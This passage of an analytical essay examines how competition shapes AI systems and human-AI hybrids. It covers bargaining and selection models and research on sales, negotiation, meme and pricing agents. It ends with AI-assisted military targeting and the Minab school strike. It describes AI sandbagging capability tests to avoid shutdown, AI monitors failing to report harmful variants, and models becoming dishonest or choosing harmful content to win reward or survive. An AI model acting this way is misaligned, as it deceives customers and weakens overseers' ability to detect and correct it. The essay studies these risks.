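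People also have some leverage if they can damage the AI's output when talks fail. In the example with *s* = 5, a fully independent AI has a selfish reason to leave them a fifth only if they could otherwise destroy more than a fifth of what it produces. The same strike or power cut matters less to an AI whose output has grown a hundredfold.

### How much alignment would have to replace it

Once the AI needs nobody and nobody can hurt it, people keep their old position only if the AI gives weight to their payoff. Mohseni calls this weight α. The AI then maximises (1 − α) times its own output plus α times people's payoff. Handing over a little more of the resources costs it (1 − α)κ per unit and brings it α times whatever people gain. At a share of one fifth, people gain at a rate of 5/e, or about 1.84. An AI with all the bargaining power will therefore leave them more than a fifth only if

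α > κ/(κ + 1.84).

The required alignment, α, is 0.84 when capability is 10 and 0.98 when it is 100. A more even balance of bargaining power would not lower these thresholds much, because under any rule for dividing the gains, α must be at least 0.76 when capability is 10 and 0.97 when it is 100.

The individual values mean little, because they depend on the units used to measure the two payoffs. The climb towards 1 matters more, and it depends on Mohseni's stated premise that as AI becomes more capable, the value it gets from an extra unit of resources grows relative to what people would get from the same unit. If *s* rises in step with capability, so that people also get more out of each acre and kilowatt, the required alignment stays near 0.73. If *s* stays at half of capability, the required alignment stays at 0.84. Mohseni also tested more than 16,000 combinations of settings by computer.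 About 42% of them required alignment of 0.9 or more with the premise in place, and none did without it. These percentages reflect the ranges he chose and are not probabilities.

The outcome of this competition therefore depends heavily on whether AI systems will have open-ended goals. An AI whose only goal was to run forty care homes well would soon have all the resources it could use. Mohseni doubts that human needs can shrink indefinitely, since people will always need some land, food and energy, while an AI with an open-ended goal could use any amount of resources.

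Goodhart's law makes the requirement harder to meet. Suppose an AI gives a weight of 0.9 to a measure of people's welfare, but the measure moves only half as much as their welfare does. Under Mohseni's formula, the AI will bargain like one with an alignment of about 0.82, just short of the 0.84 required in the example.

### What keeps benign variants in business

An AI that starts out sufficiently aligned may not stay in use, because developers constantly copy, modify and retire models. Mohseni next considers a population of variants that grow in proportion to the resources they keep. A benign variant keeps 80% and leaves people 20%, while a harmful one leaves them nothing. With no penalty, the harmful variant grows faster and eventually takes over.

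Sanctions can prevent this. A sanction is any loss that regulators, customers, developers or monitors impose on a variant for harming people. If monitors catch a harmful variant with probability 0.6 and take half its resources when they do, the expected sanction is 0.3. The harmful variant then keeps 0.7 of its resources on average, which is less than the benign variant keeps, so it dies out. In general, harmful variants invade when the expected sanction is smaller than the share that benign variants leave to people. In this example, with the penalty unchanged, they would invade if the probability of detection fell below 0.4.

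Developers increasingly use AI to monitor AI, so some of the monitors may themselves be harmful variants that fail to report others. If *z* is the harmful share of the population and monitors come from that population, detection falls to 0.6(1 − *z*). The harmful share then changes at the rate

*z*(1 − *z*)[0.2 − 0.3(1 − *z*)].

The bracket is zero when *z* is one third. When a fifth of the variants are harmful, detection is 0.48, a harmful variant keeps 0.76, and harmful variants become less common. When half are harmful, detection is 0.30, a harmful variant keeps 0.85, and the benign variants disappear. The two cases have the same rules and penalties and differ only in the starting share of harmful variants.

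The same arithmetic helps to assess Nintil's objection. A variant that gives up 5% of its resources needs its rivals to face an expected sanction of only 5%. Monitors could just reach that level by catching one offender in ten and taking half its resources. A little unselfishness therefore needs only light sanctions to protect it, though in this model it dies out without any. More generous variants need heavier sanctions.

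Detection may also become harder as AI improves. If people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, a highly capable AI would benefit from performing badly in tests. Mohseni shows that when hiding capabilities is easy enough and evaluators often miss it, both aligned and misaligned systems will do it. Evaluators could then learn very little from a poor test score. He recommends drawing monitors from outside the population they watch, and not basing the decision to halt on capability alone.

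One very generous AI cannot make up for less generous ones. When several AIs care somewhat about people, each would prefer that another support them. If even one AI with resources cares too little, it keeps its resources and grows while the generous ones give theirs away, until people's share falls to their old baseline or below.

### From AI variants to rival hybrids

Mohseni's model treats humans and AI as separate parties. In a hybrid, people are both part of the system that bargains and among those it affects, so applying his results to rival hybrids goes beyond what he proved.

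The selection result is easier to extend. Suppose the variants are chains of care homes, and some spend a fifth of their income on things that families rarely see, such as long shifts and time to talk. A harsh chain saves that money, but if inspectors catch it six times in ten and the fine takes half its income, it falls behind the others. Now suppose the regulator replaces its inspectors with software that learns what good care looks like from the industry's records. As harsh practice spreads, the software will start to treat it as normal and flag it less often, which could create a tipping point like Mohseni's.

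Other features of real firms fit the model less well. Families choose between homes, and a reputation for kindness may fill enough beds to pay for the long shifts, in which case the kind chain needs no protection. Carers in a harsh chain can report it to a newspaper. On the other hand, selection among practices can be much faster than selection among firms, because managers can copy a rival's rota settings in an afternoon, and a chain's old practices can die out without the chain going bankrupt.

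The bargaining result needs more adjustment because, as Mohseni points out, if AI remains a tool, the second party is whoever controls it, and α measures how much they care about everyone else. For the care-home company, independence becomes the share of its work that the directors and their software could do without the staff. That share may soon be high for writing rotas but stay close to zero for washing and dressing a frail resident, so managers could lose their leverage years before carers do.

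Even if an AI needs people as a group, competition among them can take away their bargaining power. Mohseni shows that if an AI can buy the same input from any of several identical groups, competition drives each group down to what it would get with no deal. Similarly, a company that can choose among a thousand interchangeable carers need not pay any of them much, however badly it needs carers, unless they unionize and bargain together. In Mohseni's computed example, 5% of people control something the AI depends on, such as chips. Even with zero alignment, they stay better off than before until independence passes 0.92. Everyone else needs an alignment of 0.81 to stay better off when independence is only 0.5. The gap exists because he assumed that the majority bargain from a weaker position and lose more in a conflict. With the same advantages as the 5%, the majority would also need no alignment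 when independence is 0.5.

### Work, wealth and time to respond

Economists often use comparative advantage to explain why people will always have something to sell. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still gains by hiring him, because typing takes time away from her clients. Mohseni cites the economics writer Noah Smith, who applies this idea to AI. Smith argues that because the supply of AI is limited, it will be profitable to use it where its lead over people is greatest and leave other work to them. His one exception is that if energy can be turned into more computing, it might be profitable to starve people to make more AI.

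Mohseni's reply accepts that people would still add something to output, but says they might not earn a living from it. If human work adds 10% to an AI's output and people need 20% of the resources to live as well as before, people and the AI may still trade, but at a price that leaves people poorer. Horses could still pull ploughs after the tractor arrived, yet the number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half. The reply seems right as far as it goes, because comparative advantage guarantees useful work but not the level of pay, which depends on quantities that nobody has yet measured for an economy with advanced AI.

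Davidson puts more weight on wealth than on work. If people earn no wages, income will go to whoever owns capital, and the owners are people. AI can invest on their behalf, and if AI systems ever earn money themselves, governments can tax it at more than 50%. People with money will still decide which films and ideas find an audience. Davidson also finds it hard to see how the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would all lose power by competing with each other, particularly if truthful AI advisers can warn them. He guesses that everyone losing power even though developers have solved alignment is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

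This is a good reply to the claim that everybody loses. It is a much weaker reply to the claim that most people lose, as he acknowledges, since only a small fraction of people own significant capital. If the care-home company came to serve only its shareholders, its residents would lose as much as if it served no one.

Davidson also tried to build the best case against his own view, and found it more convincing than he had expected. He imagined about twenty leading AI companies in several rival blocs, with hundreds of other firms adapting their models. Using slightly misaligned AI is profitable, so people adopt beliefs that justify it. Many come to prefer assistants that play down the danger. The careful minority deploy less AI, start fewer companies and own less of the economy each year. In this scenario, people's beliefs and their software's behavior reinforce each other, so it concerns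 human-AI hybrids more than AI alone.

He also argues that a gradual problem leaves people time to respond, with a better understanding of it once it has begun and powerful AI to help. But MacAskill (2025) argues in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that if AI can do research, decades of technological change might arrive within a few years, while human deliberation and institutions would speed up far less. In Mohseni's model, a party that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise to honour today's terms later, so people would do best to secure binding commitments while AI still depends on them. If they wait until everyone can see the harm, they may have little bargaining power left.

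Acting early also carries a risk. Davidson notes that people are often selfish and incompetent, and thinks that refusing to hand decisions to a well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake. For example, a care home that insisted on human-written rotas would not help its residents if software wrote rotas that were better for them.

### Breeders and natural selection

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), a reply to Hendrycks, Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich question his use of biology. They compare AI development to domestication. Wild animals evolve to look after themselves, but dogs evolved under breeders who wanted them docile. AI developers can likewise choose obedient systems and discard aggressive ones. They argue that this kind of selection need not produce selfish machines, even in a ruthless market. They agree that AI that escaped human supervision and reproduced by itself would be dangerous.

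Heylighen (2026) reaches a similar view through a different argument in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. Living things strive to survive because natural selection eliminated those that did not. A language model produces text for other people and gets its goals from their requests, so in his view it has no drive of its own to dominate anyone or compete for resources.

Both arguments weaken the prediction that selection will make software seek power. They do less to rule out divergence in a hybrid, because the company around the model already competes for resources and can supply whatever drive the model lacks. Breeders also get the traits they select for, which may not be good for the animal. They gave pugs the flat faces that buyers liked, and many pugs now struggle to breathe. Similarly, if head office keeps whichever scheduling program produces the cheapest rotas, residents may be miserable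 even though the program is perfectly obedient.

Mohseni counts developers' choices as a form of sanction, which makes the domestication argument easier to test. Domestication protects people only to the extent that developers reject variants because they harm people, and not just because they lose customers.

He is also wary of reassuring examples from nature. Mitochondria, which power most complex cells, have lived inside much larger partners for more than a billion years, but they are useful to those partners and no longer control most of their own genes. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria altogether after acquiring another way to do their essential work. People now act as the breeders, and domestication will protect them only as long as they decide which systems get copied.

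### Are hybrids a passing stage?

Competition might also remove people from hybrids. In a 2024 meta-analysis, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone examined 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to improve performance when people were better at the task than the AI, and to reduce it when the AI was better. Combinations also did worse at making decisions than at creating content.

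Imagine that the company's software alone leaves a home short of staff on 5% of days, a manager alone does so on 10%, and the two together on 7%. Removing the manager would improve the company's record and save her salary. If AI overtakes people at one task after another, competition will keep removing people from roles they hold only because of their measured performance. Bostrom anticipated something like this when he suggested that human-like minds might be efficient only under the constraints of human brains.

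The experiments do not show that whole organisations will go this way. They mostly tested single tasks that researchers could score, often with participants who had little time to learn when to trust the AI, and used systems that are now several years old. A manager's job also includes noticing when the rota addresses the wrong problem. People may also keep their roles for reasons unrelated to accuracy. The law may require a named person to take responsibility, families may pay extra for human company, and new kinds of work may appear as old ones go. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expects people's interest in other people to give humans a lasting advantage over AI.

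Even a short hybrid stage could matter a great deal, because people still have leverage then and can write the rules. The company's software learns from the rotas that managers accept today, and it may keep reproducing the managers' habits after they have left.

The end of the stage may also be hard to see, because a manager who approves every rota unread keeps her title and salary. Mohseni recommends tracking how much AI systems still depend on people as well as how capable the systems are. A company could do the same on a small scale by taking managers off rota approval in a few homes for a month. If residents and staff notice no difference, the managers had already stopped contributing to the rotas.

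## What happens when AI is tuned for sales, votes, attention and rents?

Competition can only spread a harmful variant that already exists, but a company might produce one without meaning to, just by training its AI on whatever wins customers. Researchers have tested this with simulated shoppers and voters, and economists have studied real firms that let software recommend or set their prices.

Higher profits at customers' expense do not show that a hybrid's goal has changed. Shopkeepers exaggerated long before computers, and a firm that exaggerates more because its software is good at it may still have the same goal. We can test for a change by seeing whether the firm stops when exaggeration is no longer profitable. Suppose the care-home company's AI writes misleading brochures, and the regulator then introduces fines that make them unprofitable. If the company is still pursuing profit,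 the brochures will become accurate. If they stay misleading while the company loses money, it may now be pursuing something else, such as the number of enquiries from families.

### Moloch's Bargain

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches for electronic goods on Amazon, campaign speeches for congressional candidates and social media posts about news stories. El and Zou instructed them to stay faithful to the product description, biography or article.

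For each item, the model wrote two versions. GPT-4o-mini then played an audience of 20 characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, and chose between the versions as each one. El and Zou compared two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning taught the model to imitate the version most of the audience preferred. Text feedback also taught it to predict each character's comments on the two versions. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

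Training usually made the models more persuasive. In head-to-head contests, where 50% would mean no improvement, sales pitches from the trained Llama beat the original model's about 56% of the time with either training method. Qwen's social media posts won 57.5% of the time after text feedback, although its sales pitches barely improved. El and Zou then had GPT-4o check the test outputs for five kinds of harm.

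| Harm | Model | Before training | After rejection fine-tuning | After text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Populism in speeches | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% |
| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
| Disinformation in speeches | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
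| Encouraging unsafe acts in posts | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |
| Disinformation in posts | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

Harm increased in nine of the ten rows. In one example, a trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, although the description did not mention silicone. In another, it reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the article said at least 78.

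### How large were the effects?

El and Zou's abstract gives relative increases, which can make small changes look large. The 188.6% rise in social media disinformation was from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. The 14% rise in deceptive marketing was from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more pitches in 1,024. GPT-4o checked these pitches three times, and in two runs it flagged the same share, 2.54%, before and after training. The whole increase came from the other run, so this is weak evidence that training made Llama's pitches more deceptive.

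Two of the abstract's three comparisons also pair a gain from one experiment with a harm from another. In sales, the 6.3-point gain came from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, where misrepresentation rose by 5.7%. The 14% rise in misrepresentation came from Llama with text feedback, which gained 5.9 points. In elections, the 4.9-point gain came from Llama with text feedback, but the 22.3% rise in disinformation and the 12.5% rise in populism came from Qwen with rejection fine-tuning, which gained only 2.4 points. In the Llama experiment, disinformation rose by 26.2% and populism by 8.5%, so the abstract understates the disinformation that accompanied the 4.9-point gain and overstates the populism.

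The two social media figures are comparable because both come from Qwen trained with text feedback. But the same training made Llama's posts slightly more popular while reducing its disinformation from 7.78% to 5.53%, so gaining popularity doesn't always require more disinformation.

The checks also relied on crude definitions. The disinformation check flagged any number that wasn't in the source, even a true one, and would pass a false story that contained no new numbers. The populism check looked for phrases such as "take back" and "fight for the people", which human speechwriters also use. GPT-4o seems to have applied the definitions fairly well. People labelled 20 outputs for each check, and agreed with GPT-4o on 18 of the 20 for four checks and on 16 for unsafe encouragement.

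El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town. Misrepresentation and populism still rose, by averages of 18% and 19%. Disinformation in speeches did not rise on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. Disinformation in posts rose in only one of the four combinations of model and training method.

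Thirty-eight people also compared Llama's sales pitches from before and after text feedback. They preferred the trained pitch in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), which is very close to the simulated result. This is good evidence that a model trained on simulated shoppers can become more persuasive to real ones, but it does not show that the trained pitches won by misleading people. The share of pitches containing misrepresentation rose by only 0.3 percentage points after training. Even if each of these extra pitches had turned a certain loss into a certain win, they would explain only about 0.3 points of the 5.9-point gain in the simulation. The rest must have come from better writing, or from exaggeration that the check missed.

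A company that trained its model this way would still be pursuing sales. The experiment suggests that models can become less honest when the measure they are trained on leaves out honesty, even if they are instructed to be honest. It does not show that the models acquired a new goal, because El and Zou did not test whether the trained models would stop being dishonest if dishonesty were penalized.

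### Bargaining for profit

The harm to customers was clearer in *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), which trained a model on profit instead of approval. Two copies of Qwen3-8B, one buying and one selling, haggled by text over everyday goods such as rice and soap. Suppose the seller would accept $1 for a bag of rice and the buyer would pay up to $2. Any price in between benefits both, and the $1 gap is the total gain they can share. Training rewarded the model for capturing as much of this gap as it could.

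Trained sellers raised the average price by 35% or 47% of the gap, depending on the training method. With the more aggressive method, the average price was above the buyer's limit, so buyers lost money by trading. GPT-5.2 rated each negotiator's honesty from 0 to 4, and the trained sellers' scores fell by up to 0.72 points. Buyers trained for profit also got better prices and became less honest.

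Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained one model to negotiate against itself. Prices moved in the seller's favour and fewer negotiations ended in a deal, which lost up to 14% of the available gains from trade. This is a small example of the trap that Alexander described, since training each side to win left the two sides with a smaller combined gain. The messages stayed polite and bland while the offers became extreme, so a manager who read only the messages might have missed the problem.

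The profit motive can explain both results without any new goal. When only one side was trained, it pursued profit more effectively. When both sides were trained, each still pursued its own profit, but the pair became worse at producing any.

### When harmful choices don't pay

An AI may also do harm because it wrongly expects to be rewarded for it. *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) had ten models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, choose memes to post about real news events. Posts earned karma, the points Reddit users give to content they like. Some of the memes contained slurs, mocked people's disabilities, made false claims about public figures or encouraged violence.

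The researchers changed only the models' instructions, without training them. In one condition, an agent had to reach a karma target or leave the simulation. All ten models chose harmful memes more often under this survival framing, by 14.8 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's rate rose from 39% to 61%. A follow-up with three models tested each part of the framing separately. Demanding more karma, threatening the agent or raising the target had no clear effect. Adding the elimination rule in calm language raised harmful choices from 29.6% to 38.8%.

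These choices lost karma. If a meme had a base value of *b*, a harmless post in the right community earned 6*b*. A harmful post also earned 6*b* if it stayed up, but had a 30% chance of removal, which cost 4*b*. Its expected value was therefore

0.7(6*b*) + 0.3(−4*b*) = 3*b*.

Harmful memes had slightly higher base values, but the best harmless option had a higher expected value in all 98 events. In a tournament between the ten models, the three that chose the fewest harmful memes earned the most karma. Sakib and colleagues chose the rewards, so this is weak evidence about whether real platforms reward ethical behaviour. The models' response to moderation is more informative. They kept choosing harmful memes after reading that moderators might remove them, and even raising the chance of removal to 50% did not reduce these choices.

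Sakib and colleagues also found that agents chose a harmful meme 63% of the time after a removal, but 35% of the time after a round without one. The two models that chose harmful memes about 90% of the time also had the highest removal rates in the tournament, so they account for a disproportionate share of the rounds that followed a removal. The difference therefore doesn't show that removals made agents more likely to choose harmful memes.

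Some of the harm was also mild. The researchers sorted 380 of the harmful choices by hand and judged 228 merely edgy.

In a variation closer to a human-AI hybrid, three of the models advised a client instead of investing for themselves. They recommended harmful memes about 9 percentage points more often, but also mentioned the risks more often. A human client who read those warnings could refuse the advice, though the experiment did not test whether people would.

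The results look more like a mistaken belief than a changed goal. The agents were trying to gain karma and seem to have assumed that outrage would earn it. A company using them might correct the mistake once it noticed its losses, unless its managers made the same assumption.

### Making honesty pay

Telling an AI seller to be honest may not stop it from making unsupported claims. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), AI sellers wrote listings for real products while competing for customers. Even when the sellers were told to be honest, 63% to 80% of the claims they added had no support in the product's records.

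An online marketplace can't check every claim, but it can count complaints. Some complaints are mistaken, so a simple penalty would also punish honest sellers. Yang and colleagues instead reduce a seller's reputation by

*c*(1 + λ*r*) × max(0, *D* − τ),

where *D* is the complaint rate, τ is the rate the marketplace forgives, *r* is the seller's current reputation from 0 to 1, and *c* sets the overall strength. They set τ to about 7.5% and λ to about 3.6. A seller with complaints from 6% of buyers loses nothing, while one with 20% pays for the 12.5 points above the allowance. The penalty is 4.6 times as large for a seller with a perfect reputation as for one with none. This makes up for buyers' tendency to trust highly rated sellers and complain less often about their lies.

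Sellers with worse reputations then reach fewer buyers. Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, but only 91% under a strong flat penalty that made no allowance for mistaken complaints.

The penalty alone hardly changed what the AI sellers wrote. They became much more honest only when software also prompted them to reconsider their recent changes after each fall in their rating. The prompt did not mention honesty. When the sellers also kept a memory of past falls, their fabrication rate dropped by 57 and 62 percentage points in two models, and by 17 and 34 points in the other two. A generic prompt at the same moments had almost no effect.

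A sanction can therefore protect buyers by shrinking dishonest sellers' share of the market, as in Mohseni's model, or by leading those sellers to learn to stop. They can learn this only if they connect the loss to their own conduct.

This experiment comes close to the test with the brochures. The sellers evidently lied as a means of making sales. They lied when there was no penalty, and lied less when lying lost them sales and they were prompted to think about why. Without the memory, they started lying again once their ratings recovered.

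Reputation works less well if a dishonest seller can start again under a new name. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated a used-car market in which one dishonest AI ran several seller accounts. Whenever an account's rating fell below 0.3, the AI replaced it with a new one rated 0.8. When the AI controlled nine of the twelve sellers, it took 10% to 17% of all revenue. Buyers also made fewer bids as fraud spread, so honest sellers could lose business too.

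Legal liability may help where customers can't judge quality even after a purchase, as when a driver doesn't know whether her car needed an expensive repair. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, simulated such a market with GPT-5.1 playing both experts and customers. When experts and customers dealt only once, the market largely broke down unless a liability rule made experts fix the problem or the researchers told experts to value everyone's total welfare. The liability rule brought customers back, though experts could still overcharge them. In repeated dealings, letting customers recognise individual experts had small and inconsistent effects on honesty.

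AI developers can also impose sanctions. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, its safeguards blocked the election task but not the sales and social media tasks.

### Petrol prices without an agreement

The best evidence on pricing software in real firms comes from German petrol stations, which Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu studied in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024). Software that could adjust a station's prices throughout the day became widely available in 2017. They had no list of stations that used it, so they inferred which ones did from sudden changes in how often a station altered its prices, by how much, and how quickly it responded to rivals. They also used decisions by each brand's headquarters to help separate the software's effect from other differences between stations.

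Adoption raised profit margins only at stations with competitors nearby, by an average of 9% in the 2020 working paper. Where there were just two stations, margins did not change if one adopted the software but rose by 28% if both did. The increase took about a year to appear. If the software had raised margins simply by predicting demand better, stations without local competitors should have gained too, so the pattern suggests that the software weakened competition. The evidence is indirect because the economists had to infer which stations had adopted the software.

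Managers and software can reach higher prices without anyone agreeing to collude, partly because software responds so quickly. Suppose two petrol stations each sell 1,000 litres a day at a margin of 10 cents per litre, earning €100 each. One cuts its price by a cent and takes 300 litres a day from its rival. If the rival's manager takes a week to respond, the first station earns €117 a day that week. But if the rival's software matches the cut within minutes, few drivers switch and the first station earns about €90. A manager who expects this, or a program that learns from its results, will stop cutting prices.

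Software can also learn to punish price cuts. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello simulated simple learning programs that competed on price. The programs learned, without communicating, to charge more than they would have under normal competition. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the higher level. Each program's only objective was its own profit, but the pair had an as-if goal of keeping prices high, because the two programs together restored high prices after a disturbance.

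Managers can keep using such programs because profits have improved, without knowing any of this.

AI can also push prices down. In another part of *Agent Bazaar*, five firms run by the same language model sold identical goods for 365 simulated days. With Gemini 3 Flash, the firms undercut one another until prices fell below cost, and 87% went bankrupt. The surviving firm then charged several times what the goods cost. With GPT 5.4, 67% went bankrupt, while with Claude Sonnet 4.6 every firm stayed in business and made a modest profit. Bankruptcies became more common when customers could compare more firms.

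Each German petrol station was probably still pursuing profit, but with a better tool. The change was in the local market, where two profit-seeking hybrids could together keep margins at a level neither could have sustained alone.

### Rent-setting software

RealPage is a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords of large apartment buildings. For years, the software drew on confidential information from competing landlords, including what their tenants actually paid. Managers could accept or reject each recommendation. Former employees told the news organisation ProPublica in 2022 that landlords adopted as many as 90% of the recommendations, though RealPage has said the usual rate is much lower.

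A shared adviser can weaken competition without fast responses or punishment. Suppose ten landlords in a city have empty flats. Each would normally cut rents for fear that the others will do so first. If one program advises all ten and has data on how full their buildings are, it can recommend that each hold rents steady. A landlord who follows this advice has not spoken to any rival, but she has less reason to fear being undercut if she knows that her rivals use the same program.

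In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (2024), Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim found that landlords who adopted pricing software raised rents more when demand was strong and cut them more when it was weak, which could simply be skilful pricing. Calder-Wang and Kim also compared actual rents with what landlords would charge if each maximised its own profit or if users of the software maximised their joint profit. The joint-profit model fitted the data better, and the estimated cost to tenants was about $25 a month per flat. In December 2024, the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated the cost at about $70 a month. Both estimates rely on assumptions about how tenants choose between flats, and the gap between them indicates how uncertain they are.

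The US Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage in August 2024, and later added several large landlords as defendants. In November 2025, the department announced a proposed settlement with RealPage, subject to a judge's approval. RealPage paid no fine and did not admit wrongdoing. It agreed not to use competitors' confidential data when recommending rents, and to train its models on such data only once it was at least a year old. It also agreed to remove or redesign features that limited rent cuts, and to accept a court-appointed monitor. In a separate class action by tenants, more than two dozen landlords agreed to pay over $141 million in total, also without admitting wrongdoing. The federal case against RealPage settled before a court decided whether its software had raised rents illegally.

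Landlords wanted higher rents long before they used RealPage, so this too looks like an old profit motive with a more effective tool. The settlement can help us learn more about the rents the market tends towards. If landlords reach the same rents using only public information, the confidential data was just one of several ways to get there. But if rents fall, sharing that data was a large part of what kept them high.

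### Ranking posts by engagement

Social media companies usually rank posts by predicted engagement, meaning how likely a user is to click, reply or share. Engagement helps sell advertising and is also a proxy for what users want to see. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested how good a proxy it is.

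A study in February 2023 compared the posts that Twitter's algorithm placed at the top of 806 users' feeds with the most recent posts from accounts those users followed. The users answered questions about posts from both sets. Among political posts, 62% of those the algorithm chose expressed anger, compared with 52% of the most recent ones, and 46% expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 38%. The algorithm's political posts also left users feeling worse about people on the other side.

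Across all posts, users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, so engagement had some use as a measure. But they liked the political posts it chose less than the most recent political posts. People may reply to a post because it infuriates them, and the algorithm counts that reply as a success.

Twitter's ranking is a good example of a proxy departing from what people say they want. Users are part of the system that produces this gap, since their clicks help train the ranking. But the gap is not evidence that Twitter's goal had changed. The company had been selling advertising for years, and a study of a single month could not show what the platform would do if anger stopped attracting attention. To find that out, somebody would have to change how much the company earned from angry posts and see whether the ranking changed too.

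Milli and colleagues also examined what would happen if the platform ranked posts by users' stated preferences. Users would see less anger and hostility, but perhaps fewer views from the other side. It is hard to tell whether a user who says she wants calmer politics knows what is good for her or is just giving the answer that sounds better.

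## Do military incentives push human judgement aside?

Armies compete, as companies do, and an army can gain an advantage by cutting the time its officers spend checking decisions. Suppose a missile launcher stays put for 30 minutes after firing. The other side needs 15 minutes to find it and 20 to review the target, so the launcher has always gone before anyone can approve a strike. If commanders cut the review to 10 minutes, they start hitting launchers. The launcher crews respond by moving after 20 minutes, and the review now has to take less than 5. Each side does this to the other, so both fall into the trap Alexander described. They sacrifice careful judgement and end up about as evenly matched as before.

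Commanders present speed as a major benefit of AI. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads American operations in the Middle East as head of US Central Command, said in March 2026 that AI tools help leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react", according to Klare (2026) in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The Canadian think tank CIGI warns in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* that recommendations may arrive faster than people can question them. Officers would still approve each strike, but only as a formality.

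The tempo argument is much stronger for launchers than for buildings. An army can check a building's use months before a war starts, when an extra hour of review does almost no harm. If officers review a building too quickly, they may be short of staff or under orders to produce a great many targets at once. The enemy's speed is probably not the reason.

### A budget of minutes

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the war that began on 28 February 2026. The number of people who reviewed those targets is not public, so the figures below are only an illustration. If *R* reviewers each work *H* hours on *N* targets, the time available for each target is

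60*RH*/*N* minutes.

The table assumes 1,000 targets and 12-hour shifts. The last column also assumes that three people, such as an intelligence analyst, an imagery specialist and a lawyer, must each look at every target.

| Reviewers | Minutes per target | Minutes for each of three checks |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14.4 | 4.8 |
| 50 | 36 | 12 |
| 200 | 144 | 48 |

Reviewers actually had more time for the first day's targets, because planners started work before the war. With five days to prepare, every figure would be five times as high. After the first day, reviewers had to keep up with the campaign. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 342 a day. At that rate, our 20 reviewers would have 42 minutes for each target.

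Mistakes also become more frequent as the pace rises, even if the reviewers stay just as accurate. If one target in 1,000 is wrong, an army that strikes 10 a day will hit a wrong one about every three months. At 342 a day, it will hit one about every three days.

### Maven in Iran

American officers kept up this pace with the help of the Maven Smart System. Maven is a decision-support system, meaning software that ranks or recommends options while a person formally decides. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to search drone footage for possible militant hideouts. Palantir, an American software company, has since extended it to combine radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other sources into a single picture of the battlefield.

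According to Klare, Maven identified high-priority targets in Iran, found the unit best placed to strike each one, and suggested weapons and directions of attack. In late 2024, the Pentagon had added Claude, a language model made by the AI company Anthropic, which let officers ask for a list of missile batteries or radar stations ranked by strategic importance. After a strike, the system could read the damage reports and propose a new list within minutes. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said officers could now go from identifying a target to attacking it "all from one system".

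*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites an earlier finding that twenty people using Maven performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than two thousand people in the 2003 Iraq war. Many of those two thousand presumably spent their time relaying information, but some might also have noticed when a target looked wrong.

Officials have consistently described Maven as an aid to human decisions. In Cooper's account, the software sifts the data and leaders decide. Klare writes, more guardedly, that officers "supposedly" review every target before a strike. Both descriptions could fit an officer who reads each file closely or one who approves whatever is at the top of the list. Even so, Maven became central to American military operations within about a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*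 (2026). Before the attack on Iran, it cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The Los Angeles Times reports more than 150 people killed, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reports 168 in Press TV's *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026), and Klare reports more than 170.

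The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. By 2017, walls and separate entrances divided it from the base, and a commercial satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch, brightly painted walls and playground markings. In 2019, an American analyst recorded changes at the site in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Targeting officials also relied on satellite images that were about seven years old and did not show the school, according to New York Times reporting cited in The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*.

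Some people apparently knew that the database was unreliable. CNN reported in July that military personnel had ignored warnings about old entries in it (Σγούρδου, 2026).

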